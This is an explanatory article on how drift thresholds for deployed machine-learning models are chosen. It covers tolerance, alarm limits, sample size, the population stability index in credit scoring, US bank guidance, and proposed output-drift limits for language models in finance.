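# Drift thresholds for monitoring deployed AI models: how tolerances are chosen and what they miss

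## What a drift threshold is and how its value is set

A drift threshold is a limit on how far a deployed machine-learning model's inputs, outputs or performance may move from a recorded reference before someone gets an alert or takes the model out of service. Drift is any such movement away from the reference. Organisations usually test a model before deploying it, but the test describes only how the model performed that day on the inputs the testers chose. Afterwards, the model or the inputs it receives can change. For example, a hospital's patients may grow older, users may find new ways to ask for things, or a supplier may replace the model behind an interface without changing its name.

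Monitoring of this kind is far from universal, even where mistakes hurt people. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for post-deployment surveillance in only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that should decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and keeps a large pool of such requests for testing. Before release, its staff test the assistant on a random sample from the pool, and it declines 95% of the requests. Each week they repeat the test with a new random sample of the same size. One week the assistant declines 93%. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the drop is a cause for concern.

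### The parts of a monitor

The 95% is one entry in the reference profile, the recorded set of rates, scores or distributions that the staff compare with later behaviour. A useful profile also records the prompts, model version and settings that produced the figures, and who or what judged whether an answer counted as a refusal. Without that record, the staff can't tell a change of judge from a change in the model.

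The deviation statistic expresses how far the current measurements are from the profile. Here it is the difference between two percentages, a drop of 2 points. For a whole distribution, such as patients' ages or prompt lengths, analysts need a distance between distributions. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To calculate it, the analyst compares the shares of old and new data that fall below each possible cut-off and takes the largest gap.

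The staff also have to choose a time window, the period from which the current sample is drawn. A longer window reduces noise because it contains more data, but it also averages days before a change with days after it. If the assistant's refusal rate falls by 4 percentage points halfway through the week, the average for the week falls by only 2.

The alarm limit is the value of the deviation statistic at which an alert fires and some action follows. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group at the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. It describes two limits, a lower one for a warning and a higher one for intervention. The appropriate intervention depends on the speed of the drift as well as its size. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system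 may justify suspending it, while a slow, small one in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next routine update.

### Drift in inputs, in outcomes and in the relation between them

Rotalinti and colleagues classify drift by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y has changed, where X is the model's inputs and Y is the outcome it should predict.

- *Covariate drift* is a change in the inputs, P(X). They imagine a model that picks up early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech, whose makers trained it on native English speakers from one region. Doctors across the country start to use it, and it flags healthy people as impaired, because the national recordings contain accents and dialects that the training data lacked.
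- *Target drift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), as when the COVID-19 pandemic altered the rate of pneumonia.
- *Concept drift* is a change in the relation, P(Y|X). Doctors revise the blood-sugar criterion for diabetes, and a patient with the same readings now belongs in a different class.

One event can cause several of these at once. Vaccination against COVID-19 lowered the prevalence of the disease and also changed the relation between infection and death.

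Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), many call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift", others call the same two changes "concept drift" and "data drift", and some use "concept drift" only for changes that happen continuously. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. It also distinguishes three kinds of drift by pace. In abrupt drift, one distribution suddenly replaces another. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while as the new one becomes more common. In incremental drift, the distribution changes continuously, with no clear before and after.

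According to *What Changed?* (2026), a monitor that measures only inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A monitor that measures only errors classifies every alarm as such a change, even when only the inputs have changed. A changed relation calls for retraining, but retraining when only the inputs have changed wastes labelled data and can make the model's stated confidence less accurate. The paper's monitor tracks both inputs and errors. In 40 simulated runs it gave no false alarms, missed no drift and identified the type of drift correctly each time, though by the paper's calculation this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

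The company's refusal test deliberately keeps the same pool of prompts and the same correct response to each, so a real fall in the refusal rate must come from the model, the software around it, or the judge. But the test cannot show that users have started sending requests in a language in which the assistant declines less often. To detect that, the staff would have to sample live traffic and have someone judge the answers.

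Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should raise an alarm for harmful shifts but not benign ones, and should tell them apart by measuring the model's errors instead of its inputs. One of their experiments shows why changes in the inputs are a poor guide to harm. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, gave it distorted ones, and tested whether its error had risen by more than 10%. Only moving the digit within the frame, arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye, consistently did serious damage to the network's accuracy.

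Error rates can also miss important changes. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that when doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a fixed level, new inputs can change how many people get treated even if the model still ranks patients correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test could classify such a shift as benign, although a clinic with twice as many patients to treat as expected might consider it harmful.

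### Tolerance, alarm limit and minimum detectable drift

People use "threshold" for three different numbers, and much of the trouble with monitoring comes from treating them as one.

The tolerance is the largest true change that the people responsible are willing to accept. It is a judgement about harm and cannot be derived from data. Suppose the company settles on 2 points. This lets wrong answers rise from 5% to 7% of these requests, a 40% increase. If users send 100,000 such requests a month, the company has agreed to accept 2,000 additional harmful answers a month. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow a tolerance to be stated as either an absolute or a relative rise in error. They also allow a fixed floor that does not depend on the reference, such as an alert whenever accuracy drops below 80%.

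The alarm limit is a setting in the monitor. The staff can change it in a minute.

The minimum detectable drift is a fact about sample size: the smallest true change that a test will find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Two samples of n prompts from an unchanged model will seldom give the same percentage. The difference between them scatters around zero with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. This scatter is the larger part of the noise floor, the deviation that shows up when nothing has changed. A measured difference counts as significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. For a true drop d to clear that bar 80% of the time, d has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, so 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives

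n ≈ 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 95%, the prompts needed in each of the two samples come to:

| True drop to find | Prompts per sample | Allowing for the wider scatter of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 300 | about 430 |
| 2 points | about 1,860 | about 2,210 |
| 1 point | about 7,450 | about 8,150 |

The simple formula assumes that both samples vary as much as a 95% rate would. A rate that has fallen to 90% varies more, and the last column accounts for this, but the other calculations here use the simple formula. With either formula, halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Using the same prompts both times usually requires fewer, because a hard prompt tends to be hard both times and some of the noise cancels, but the result holds only for those prompts. If the judge has drifted, a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

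Suppose the staff now test 1,860 prompts a week and set the alarm limit at 2 points, equal to the tolerance. If the true drop is exactly 2 points, the measured drop scatters around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so half the time it falls below the limit and the monitor misses the change. A bigger sample doesn't fix this, because it narrows the scatter but leaves it centred on the limit.

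To miss such a drop only 10% of the time, the staff have to lower the limit by about 1.28 standard deviations, to roughly 1.1 points. An unchanged model will then show a drop that large in about 6% of checks. For one measure checked weekly, that is a manageable three false alarms a year. A company that tracks 20 such measures weekly makes 1,040 checks a year and should expect about 66 false alarms, more than one a week, and the people who receive them may well stop reading them. More data would reduce the false alarms, but the company would need about 4,500 prompts per measure per week, and a reference sample as large, to keep misses at 10% and expect around one false alarm a year across all 20 measures.

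The 66 false alarms will also arrive unevenly, because the staff keep using the same reference sample, which is itself a random draw. If a measure is 95.5% in that sample when the true rate was 95%, it gives a false alarm in about 12% of weeks. If it is 94.5%, false alarms nearly vanish, but the monitor misses a true 2-point drop about twice as often as planned.

Podkopaev and Ramdas build this uncertainty into the rule. Their alert fires only when a lower confidence bound on the current error exceeds an upper confidence bound on the reference error plus the tolerance. In one simulation, they used a tolerance of 5 points and a reference sample of 1,000 items, and the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured reference error. An alert therefore required the lower bound on the current error to be more than about 7.5 points above the measured reference error. The extra 2.5 points came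 from the small size of the reference sample.

### Repeated checks and detection delay

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single check of the data. If a team checks one measure every week for 52 weeks and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the more extreme habit of checking again whenever new data arrive. They generated 1,000 sequences of random outcomes with a fixed true average, and computed a conventional lower bound on that average which should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that error rate when they checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked continuously, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon went well past 10%. The standard fix is to split the permitted error among the checks. This controls the overall error, but it doesn't account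 for how much successive checks overlap, and the bounds become so wide that the test loses much of its power to find real changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead recommend confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level however often somebody checks.

The drawback is detection delay, the time from the start of a change to the first alert. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of tolerance test to a small language model that answered benchmark questions. Correct answers from humans are expensive, so at each step the method takes one question with a known answer and fifteen without. A second model supplies the missing fifteen answers, and the method uses the labelled questions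 to estimate and remove that model's bias. From step 200 onwards, the researchers introduced questions that the monitored model could not answer correctly. The true error passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labelled questions.

The delay was about 300 steps from the start of the change, and using unlabelled data saved 30. The test could not have detected the change in the first 80 steps, because it tracks error averaged over the whole period since monitoring began. The same averaging would badly delay the refusal monitor. After half a year of good results, a sudden 4-point drop would take another half year to pull the running average down by 2 points. Zhang and colleagues say they want to detect persistent degradation, not momentary lapses, which is reasonable, but a company worried about weapons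 advice would want to average over a shorter period. Their default settings also allow a 25% chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delay.

### Who has to prove what

A statistical test keeps its starting assumption unless the data provide enough evidence against it. If the assumption is that nothing has changed, the monitor alerts only when the sample shows a change. If the assumption is that any drop is within the tolerance, the monitor alerts only when the sample shows a larger one. If the assumption is that the drop *exceeds* the tolerance, the monitor approves the model only when the sample rules that out. Statisticians call this last approach equivalence testing or, where only a drop matters, non-inferiority testing.

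For the refusal monitor, with a 2-point tolerance and a one-sided 5% error rate throughout, the rules work out as follows.

| Rule | 300 prompts per sample | 1,860 prompts per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if a change is shown | measured drop above 2.9 points | above 1.2 points |
| Alert if a drop beyond the tolerance is shown | above 4.9 points | above 3.2 points |
| Approve if a drop beyond the tolerance is ruled out | only if the rate has *risen* by at least 0.9 points | drop below 0.8 points |

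Suppose the staff test 300 prompts and measure a drop of 1 point. Under either alert rule, the assistant stays in service and staff get no alert. Under the approval rule, it fails because a sample that small cannot exclude a true drop of 2 points. Both results are consistent with the data, but the rules treat inconclusive evidence differently. An alert rule creates a poor incentive, because a company that tests less gets fewer alerts about real changes. An approval rule requires the company to collect enough evidence to pass, but even with 1,860 prompts, an assistant that has not changed would fail about one check in eight.

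Dolin and colleagues' main test is an alert rule with a tolerance. Its null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than τ, an amount the user chooses to reflect a "clinically-meaningful drop". They correctly keep this tolerance separate from the alarm limit, which is the critical value at which the evidence counts against the null hypothesis. But they claim too much when they write that the test is particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance. If it raises no alert, performance may have held up, or the sample may have been too small to show that it had not, so a hospital that wants to demonstrate sustained performance needs the approval rule.

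An alert rule probably suits weekly monitoring, because it involves so many checks. The case for an approval rule is stronger when a company wants to replace the model with a new version, because the company can choose the timing and pay for a large sample.

### Where the value comes from

In practice, people set drift thresholds by convention, by how much the metric varies through noise, or by how much harm the drift could do. Credit scorers, for example, customarily use thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 for the population stability index, which measures how much a population has changed.

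A noise-based limit is a multiple of the scatter seen in an unchanged model, commonly three standard deviations. In the refusal example, with 1,860 prompts, this gives a limit of 2.1 points and only one or two false alarms a year across 20 measures, but the monitor would miss a true 2-point drop more than half the time. With 100,000 prompts, the limit falls to 0.3 points, and alerts would fire for changes the company has already decided to tolerate. The method controls false alarms but doesn't take into account how much damage a change would do.

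Setting a limit based on harm means estimating the damage a given drop in performance would do, then working back to a tolerance, as some researchers have done for breast screening. This kind of limit is the hardest to set. Rotalinti and colleagues observe that there is no universal unit for the size of a drift, and that a screening system may tolerate more false positives than a diagnostic or triage system can tolerate missed cases. They want thresholds fixed in advance and linked to clinical concern, but open to revision, because the consequences of a drift may appear long after it occurs.

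There is no agreed standard for setting drift thresholds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on the views of more than 250 workshop participants and on 87 papers. It lists the detection of performance degradation and drift as a "barrier", meaning a known obstacle to good monitoring, and establishing baselines and thresholds as a "gap", meaning an area that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They also complained of a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements, and another that it was unclear what the plan was once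 a monitor had found an anomaly. The report leaves open how often to check and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk.

AI 800-4 records opinions and recommends no method or value for a drift threshold. Its evidence on drift is limited to a few questions from participants and a passage from Dolin and colleagues. Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave language models out of their framework, whereas Rao and colleagues are mainly concerned with generative systems. Rao and colleagues also ended their literature review at June 2025, too early to include the work of Zhang and colleagues on a language model. Still, the workshops brought together model developers, deployers, outside evaluators and staff of US federal agencies, and if any of them had an accepted procedure for choosing a drift threshold, the report does not include it.

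## Credit scoring: the 0.10 and 0.25 limits of the population stability index

The 0.10 and 0.25 limits come from consumer lending. A lender's scorecard gives each applicant points for attributes such as income, age and recent credit enquiries, adds them into a score, and converts the score into a probability of default. Default usually means missing three payments within twelve months. The lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off, and may also use the score to set the interest rate and credit limit.

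### Why lenders watch their applicants

A lender can check a scorecard by comparing the defaults it predicted with the defaults that happened, but this takes time. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%. The business has to wait twelve months before it can count whether about five of them defaulted. If the scorecard became inaccurate in January, the lender would get the full result for January's customers a year later, after approving many more loans with the same scorecard. Even then, 100 customers would be too few to show whether the scorecard was wrong, because chance alone often moves the count by two or three.

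Lenders therefore also monitor who applies, which they can measure immediately. They compare the scores or attributes of recent applicants with those of the people whose records they used to build the scorecard. A large difference is a reason to investigate, because a scorecard fitted to one population may predict badly for another.

A high population stability index is only a reason to look closer. The index can reveal covariate drift, here a change in the mix of applicants. It cannot reveal concept drift, in which people with the same attributes become more or less likely to default, because it contains no information about who defaulted. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter dated March 2007 in a US bank regulator's manual for its examiners, blurs this distinction by describing the index as a measure of erosion in a model's predictive power.

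### The index and its bands

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), an analyst divides the reference applicants into groups by score. Ten groups of about 10% each are usual, according to Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the documentation for a statistics package. The analyst then finds what share of recent applicants falls into each of the same groups. If eᵢ is the reference share of group i and aᵢ is its current share,

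PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

A group whose share has not changed adds zero. Any other group adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

The index is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences. One, Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / eᵢ), measures how badly the reference shares eᵢ describe data that follow the current shares aᵢ. The other swaps the two populations, so the sum is the same whichever one the analyst treats as the reference.

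By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and 0.25 or more suggests rebuilding the scorecard. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) says the index's origins are poorly documented. The earliest source it cites for the index is E. M. Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, which introduced the name and used the two limits in an example. It traces the formula to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in 1948. Lewis stated no statistical hypothesis, and Potgieter and colleagues found nothing connecting the limits to a particular size of population shift or to sampling error. Later textbooks repeated the limits. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also observes that people use the bands without reference to the rates of false alarms and misses.

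If scores follow a bell curve and only the average shifts, the PSI before grouping equals the square of that shift, measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.25 corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation, and 0.10 to a shift of about a third. A fall in scores that produces a PSI of 0.10 raises the share of applicants in what used to be the lowest-scoring tenth from 10% to nearly 17%, and a lender that follows the bands accepts any smaller change as "little".

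Three groups are enough to show what this can mean for losses.

| Group | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Middle scores | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High scores | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.041 |

The PSI is 0.08, so the population passes as stable even though the low-scoring group has grown by half. Suppose that 10% of the low group default, 4% of the middle group and 1% of the high group. If the lender approves everyone, its expected default rate rises from 4.3% to 5.2%, or 90 more defaults in every 10,000 loans. If the low and high groups swapped default rates, the same shift would reduce defaults by 90, but the PSI would still be 0.08, because the index measures how much the mix has changed and ignores the direction of the change and its effect on defaults.

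### Why the same limit behaves differently in small and large samples

The PSI has a noise floor, and its average height for two samples from an unchanged population follows from a short calculation. When the shares are close together, ln(aᵢ / eᵢ) is roughly (aᵢ − eᵢ)/eᵢ, and the index becomes

PSI ≈ Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

With n applicants in one sample and m in the other, the average squared difference for a group is eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by eᵢ and adding up all B groups gives an average PSI of about

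(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

Yurdakul's main result, as du Pisanie and colleagues report it, goes further and gives the whole distribution. If nothing has changed, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. From this an analyst can calculate how often an unchanged population would exceed any limit. For ten groups and two samples of equal size, the approximate figures are:

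| Applicants in each sample | Average PSI with no change | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 | Limit with a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | almost none | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | almost none | almost none | 0.003 |

A lender with 100 applicants in each sample would investigate after most checks even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 in each sample, it would almost never have a false alarm, but the 0.10 and 0.25 limits would miss far smaller changes that samples of that size could detect.

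Potgieter and colleagues checked the small-sample problem by simulating a million datasets for each setting. They treated the reference shares as exact, so only the current sample added noise. With 50 borrowers in ten groups and no underlying change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the datasets, somewhat more than the 19% that the chi-square approximation gives. With 100 borrowers, it did so in 0.9%. In practice, the South African banks whose reports they cite have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

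They then simulated a real change, with a true PSI of 0.10. The index reached 0.25 in 55% of datasets with 50 borrowers but in only 0.03% of datasets with 500. With 500 borrowers the measured PSI lies close to its true value, so it should seldom reach 0.25 when the true value is 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues present the second figure as a failure to detect a moderate shift, which is not quite fair. In a large sample the alarm limit works almost like a tolerance, but nobody chose it by asking how large a shift a lender can withstand.

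### Limits that change with the sample

Lenders could replace the bands with the values in the table's last column, which keep the false alarm rate at 5% for any sample size. Potgieter and colleagues object that such a test still checks for any change at all. They propose the Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS), which allows for a tolerable amount of change. Its formula, Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ, is the same as the approximation to the PSI above, and in their larger samples the PRS and PSI are often identical to four decimal places. The two statistics differ in how their limits are set.

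The method starts with δ, the largest change in any group's share that the lender will tolerate, and a second, larger change, usually 2δ. An index above the upper limit calls for rebuilding the model. The index has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit while no group's share has changed by more than δ. If the index is below the lower limit, the model can stay in use without closer monitoring. The index has only a 10% chance of falling below that limit when the groups' shares have changed by 2δ. The upper limit is thus an alert rule with a tolerance, and the lower one resembles an approval rule. In simulations with 100,000 samples per setting, both error rates were close to the chosen values.

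Potgieter and colleagues also applied the method to anonymised data from a large South African financial services provider. In one case, 10,000 borrowers should have been spread evenly across 20 groups of 500, but two groups had shrunk to 150 and 170. The PSI was 0.106, which warrants only an investigation under the customary bands, while the PRS indicated a rebuild. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers, one of five groups had fallen from ten borrowers to two. There the PSI of 0.31 indicated a rebuild, while the PRS indicated only closer monitoring. An unchanged population would produce a PRS that high about 5% of the time, so the milder response seems reasonable.

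The weak point is the value of δ, which Potgieter and colleagues describe as the organisation's risk tolerance. But their recommended formula sets δ at a multiple (0.7 in their examples) of the standard error of a group's share, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows.

| Borrowers and groups | Tolerated change per group (δ) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 5 groups | 4.0 points | 0.074 | 0.257 |
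| 500 in 10 groups | 0.94 points | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 in 10 groups | 0.47 points | 0.0077 | 0.0122 |
| 10,000 in 20 groups | 0.15 points | 0.0039 | 0.0044 |

Having more customers does not make a lender less able to bear a given change in them. In another of the provider's samples of 10,000, the most changed group went from 5% of borrowers to 5.7% and the PSI was 0.0045, yet the PRS still indicated a rebuild. At the other end of the table, the lower limit for 50 borrowers is below 0.08, the average value for an unchanged population. By the chi-square approximation, about 45% of checks on an unchanged portfolio of that size would lead to closer monitoring or a rebuild. The recommended δ is in effect a limit based on noise, although the method allows one based on harm.

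Potgieter and colleagues give a way to choose a better δ. They prove that if no group's share moves by more than δ, the portfolio's expected default rate cannot change by more than δ times the sum of the groups' default rates. In the three-group example, that sum is 10% + 4% + 1% = 15%, so a lender that can accept a 0.3-point rise in the default rate could set δ at 2 points. The 10-point shift that passed under the PSI would then be five times too large. For the provider's 10,000 borrowers in 20 groups, a δ of 1 point would raise the upper limit from 0.0044 to about 0.05, and the sample with a PSI of 0.0045 would pass. Potgieter and colleagues warn that their mathematics relies on δ being small relative to the groups, which limits the values a lender can choose.

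Du Pisanie and colleagues also review a similar but simpler rule that du Pisanie and a co-author had proposed earlier. It compares the largest relative change in any group's share, 50% in the three-group example, with a limit that the lender makes stricter the more it stands to lose from an inaccurate scorecard. The lender can leave out groups to which it never gives credit, since a change there costs it nothing. The rule's drawback is that a small group can easily trigger it, since growth from 1% to 1.5% of applicants is also a 50% change.

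### Significant but trivial shifts

The argument for keeping fixed bands is that a significance test will flag almost any change if there is enough data. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard built on 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of 100,000 in which 50.5% are men. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so by the usual standards the population has changed. Few lenders would care about a change this small, and the PSI is 0.0001, far below the 0.10 limit.

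Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, make the same case with real data. They compared US cancer-registry counts between pairs of years, drawn from 2000 and 2015 to 2020, by patients' age, sex and type of cancer. Chi-square tests were significant for most pairs, yet Cramér's V, which measures the strength of a difference from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09. The PSI seemed to do better than the significance tests, because it stayed low for neighbouring years and rose well above 0.25 for some comparisons with 2000. The highest value was 2.96, for patients' ages in 2000 and 2016.

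That value is a hundred times too large because Lu and colleagues put percentages into the formula, while the usual limits are meant for proportions. For patients aged 65 to 69, for example, they used 13.55 and 16.54 instead of 0.1355 and 0.1654. Calculated with proportions, the highest PSI for any pair of years in the study is about 0.03, which is below the 0.10 limit.

Half of their argument still holds after the correction. With more than 240,000 patients in each of the two years, chance alone would give an average PSI of about 0.0001 for age, so the change since 2000 is certainly real, and a significance test also flags much smaller changes. But the study no longer shows that the PSI with its customary bands picks out the changes that matter. Lu and colleagues expected a substantial difference between 2000 and recent years. The share of patients aged 75 to 79 fell from 13.6% to 10.5%,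 yet the bands class this as little change. Whether the bands are right depends on how the data will be used, which can't be determined from a p-value or a PSI.

### Changes the index misses

The PSI uses only the share of applicants in each group, so a change inside a group has no effect on it. Suppose the lowest group contains everyone who scores below 600, and the average score in that group falls from 580 to 520 while its share remains at 10%. The group's contribution to the index is still zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise lenders to test the ungrouped values as well, since these can begin to change before the group shares do.

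If a group has no current applicants, the PSI is infinite because the formula contains the logarithm of zero. Potgieter and colleagues avoid this by leaving the empty group out of the sum, but then its disappearance barely raises the PSI. If one of ten equal groups vanishes and its share spreads evenly over the other nine, their version of the PSI is only 0.01.

Changes in one attribute can also lower applicants' predicted risk while changes in another raise it, leaving the average predicted default rate unchanged. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that an analyst who watches only this average would wrongly conclude that the population is stable. Lenders therefore calculate the index for individual attributes too.

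The PSI's most serious gap is that it misses changes in the relation between score and default. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which industry figures predict 1 bad account in 20, but a bank finds 5 in 20. If the bank's rate had risen from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20 while the distribution of its applicants' scores stayed the same, the PSI would have remained zero. A recession could have this effect. The FDIC notes that people in difficulty may pay their secured debts first, leaving credit-card lenders among the last to be paid. When these borrowers applied, their incomes and credit records might have looked much like those of earlier applicants.

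The opposite error occurs when the data change but the risk stays the same. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, more than two credit enquiries within two months count as a sign of high risk on a scorecard. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for its advertising. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry on file, which takes some of them above two although they are no more likely to default. The PSI rises, and an analyst has to find the cause.

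### What US bank guidance requires

US bank regulators do not prescribe the 0.10 and 0.25 limits. The FDIC's manual chapter lists the PSI as one of several common tests but gives no limits for it. It tells examiners that they generally don't need to know the details of such tests, but should expect a bank's managers to be able to explain the ones the bank uses.

The main US guidance on model risk management used to be SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text, contains no numeric limits for drift and leaves the choice of thresholds to the bank. It says that persistent deviations outside a bank's own "established performance thresholds" may warrant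 adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. It also says that models with more influence on the business deserve more rigorous oversight, which is consistent with du Pisanie and colleagues' advice to set stricter limits where a lender has more to lose.

The guidance also does little to constrain banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticise a bank for not complying. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models in its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026). A US bank that uses the customary bands is therefore following an industry habit, and would have to justify them itself if an examiner asked.

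SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and other AI, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic systems as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore sets no expectations for how far a language model that handles customers' transactions may drift, although researchers have begun to propose limits for such models. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic systems.

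## Language models in finance and safety-critical use: proposed limits that differ by stakes

Between November 2025 and July 2026, researchers published three proposals with numerical limits for language models. Two concern finance, and the third covers any use but sets a tighter limit for safety-critical systems. All three allow less deviation for some uses or kinds of error than for others. These differences are useful only if they reflect how much harm an error would do, so it matters where each number comes from.

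### A 5% tolerance from accounting

Banks use language models to answer questions about company filings, draft messages to clients and write database queries. An auditor may ask a bank to reproduce an answer months later, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measures how often this happens. It compares repeated runs of an unchanged model, so what it calls "output drift" is the noise floor. A bank could use the same measures to compare today's answers with recorded ones.

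One measure, the normalised edit distance, compares wording. It is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer answer. Khatchadourian and Franco count two answers as identical only if this distance is zero.

The other measure, "factual drift", compares content. Two answers differ if they cite different sources or if

|number in answer 1 − number in answer 2| > 0.05

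Khatchadourian and Franco describe the 0.05 as a 5% tolerance that reflects materiality thresholds in GAAP, the accounting rules for US companies. An accounting error is material if it is large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. Citations get no tolerance, because a changed citation would break rules on sourcing. But a citation in their experiment names a whole annual filing of 1.4 to 1.7 million characters, so two answers can rely on different pages and still match.

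It is unclear whether a difference of exactly 5% passes. It passes under the formula, which uses "greater than", but Khatchadourian and Franco also write that a model fails the threshold if it reports $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million, which is a difference of exactly 5%.

A bigger problem is that the formula subtracts one number from the other without dividing by either, so it doesn't calculate a percentage. If the software reads the amounts in dollars, $1,000,000.10 fails against $1,000,000.00. If it converts percentages to fractions, a default rate of 6% passes against one of 2%, because 0.06 − 0.02 is only 0.04.

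They tested five models on three tasks: questions about the 2024 filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, short client summaries with a fixed disclaimer, and database queries. For the queries, they also required the resulting total to be within 5% of the known correct one. They ran each combination of model and task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs in all. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it should always pick the likeliest. These are the shares of identical answers at temperature zero:

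| Model | Questions on filings | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the share of Qwen's answers about filings that were identical fell to 56%, and in some settings up to 37.5% of its runs contained a different number or citation.

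Khatchadourian and Franco then sorted the models into tiers. A model qualifies for every regulated task if all its answers at temperature zero were identical, and for none if 50% or fewer were. The tiers depend on exact wording, so the 5% tolerance doesn't affect them. A perfect score in 16 runs is weak evidence of perfect consistency. By their confidence interval, the true rate could be as low as 81%. A model that departs from its usual answer once in 20 runs would still score 16 out of 16 about 44% of the time.

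The research behind IBM's tutorial *Output Drift in Financial LLMs Workshop* concluded that small models are better suited to regulated work than large ones, but later evidence does not support this. The tutorial includes results from Paul Merrison of FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, who found that Mistral-7B, a small model, was consistent in only 33% of runs on questions about documents. He concluded that consistency depends on the particular model and not on its size.

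Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. A model that gives the same wrong figure every time has no drift by their measures. The workshop material reports no detectable correlation between how consistently financial agents decide and how accurate they are (r = −0.11, p = 0.63). Those values imply only about 20 data points, too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

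### The accounting rule behind the 5%

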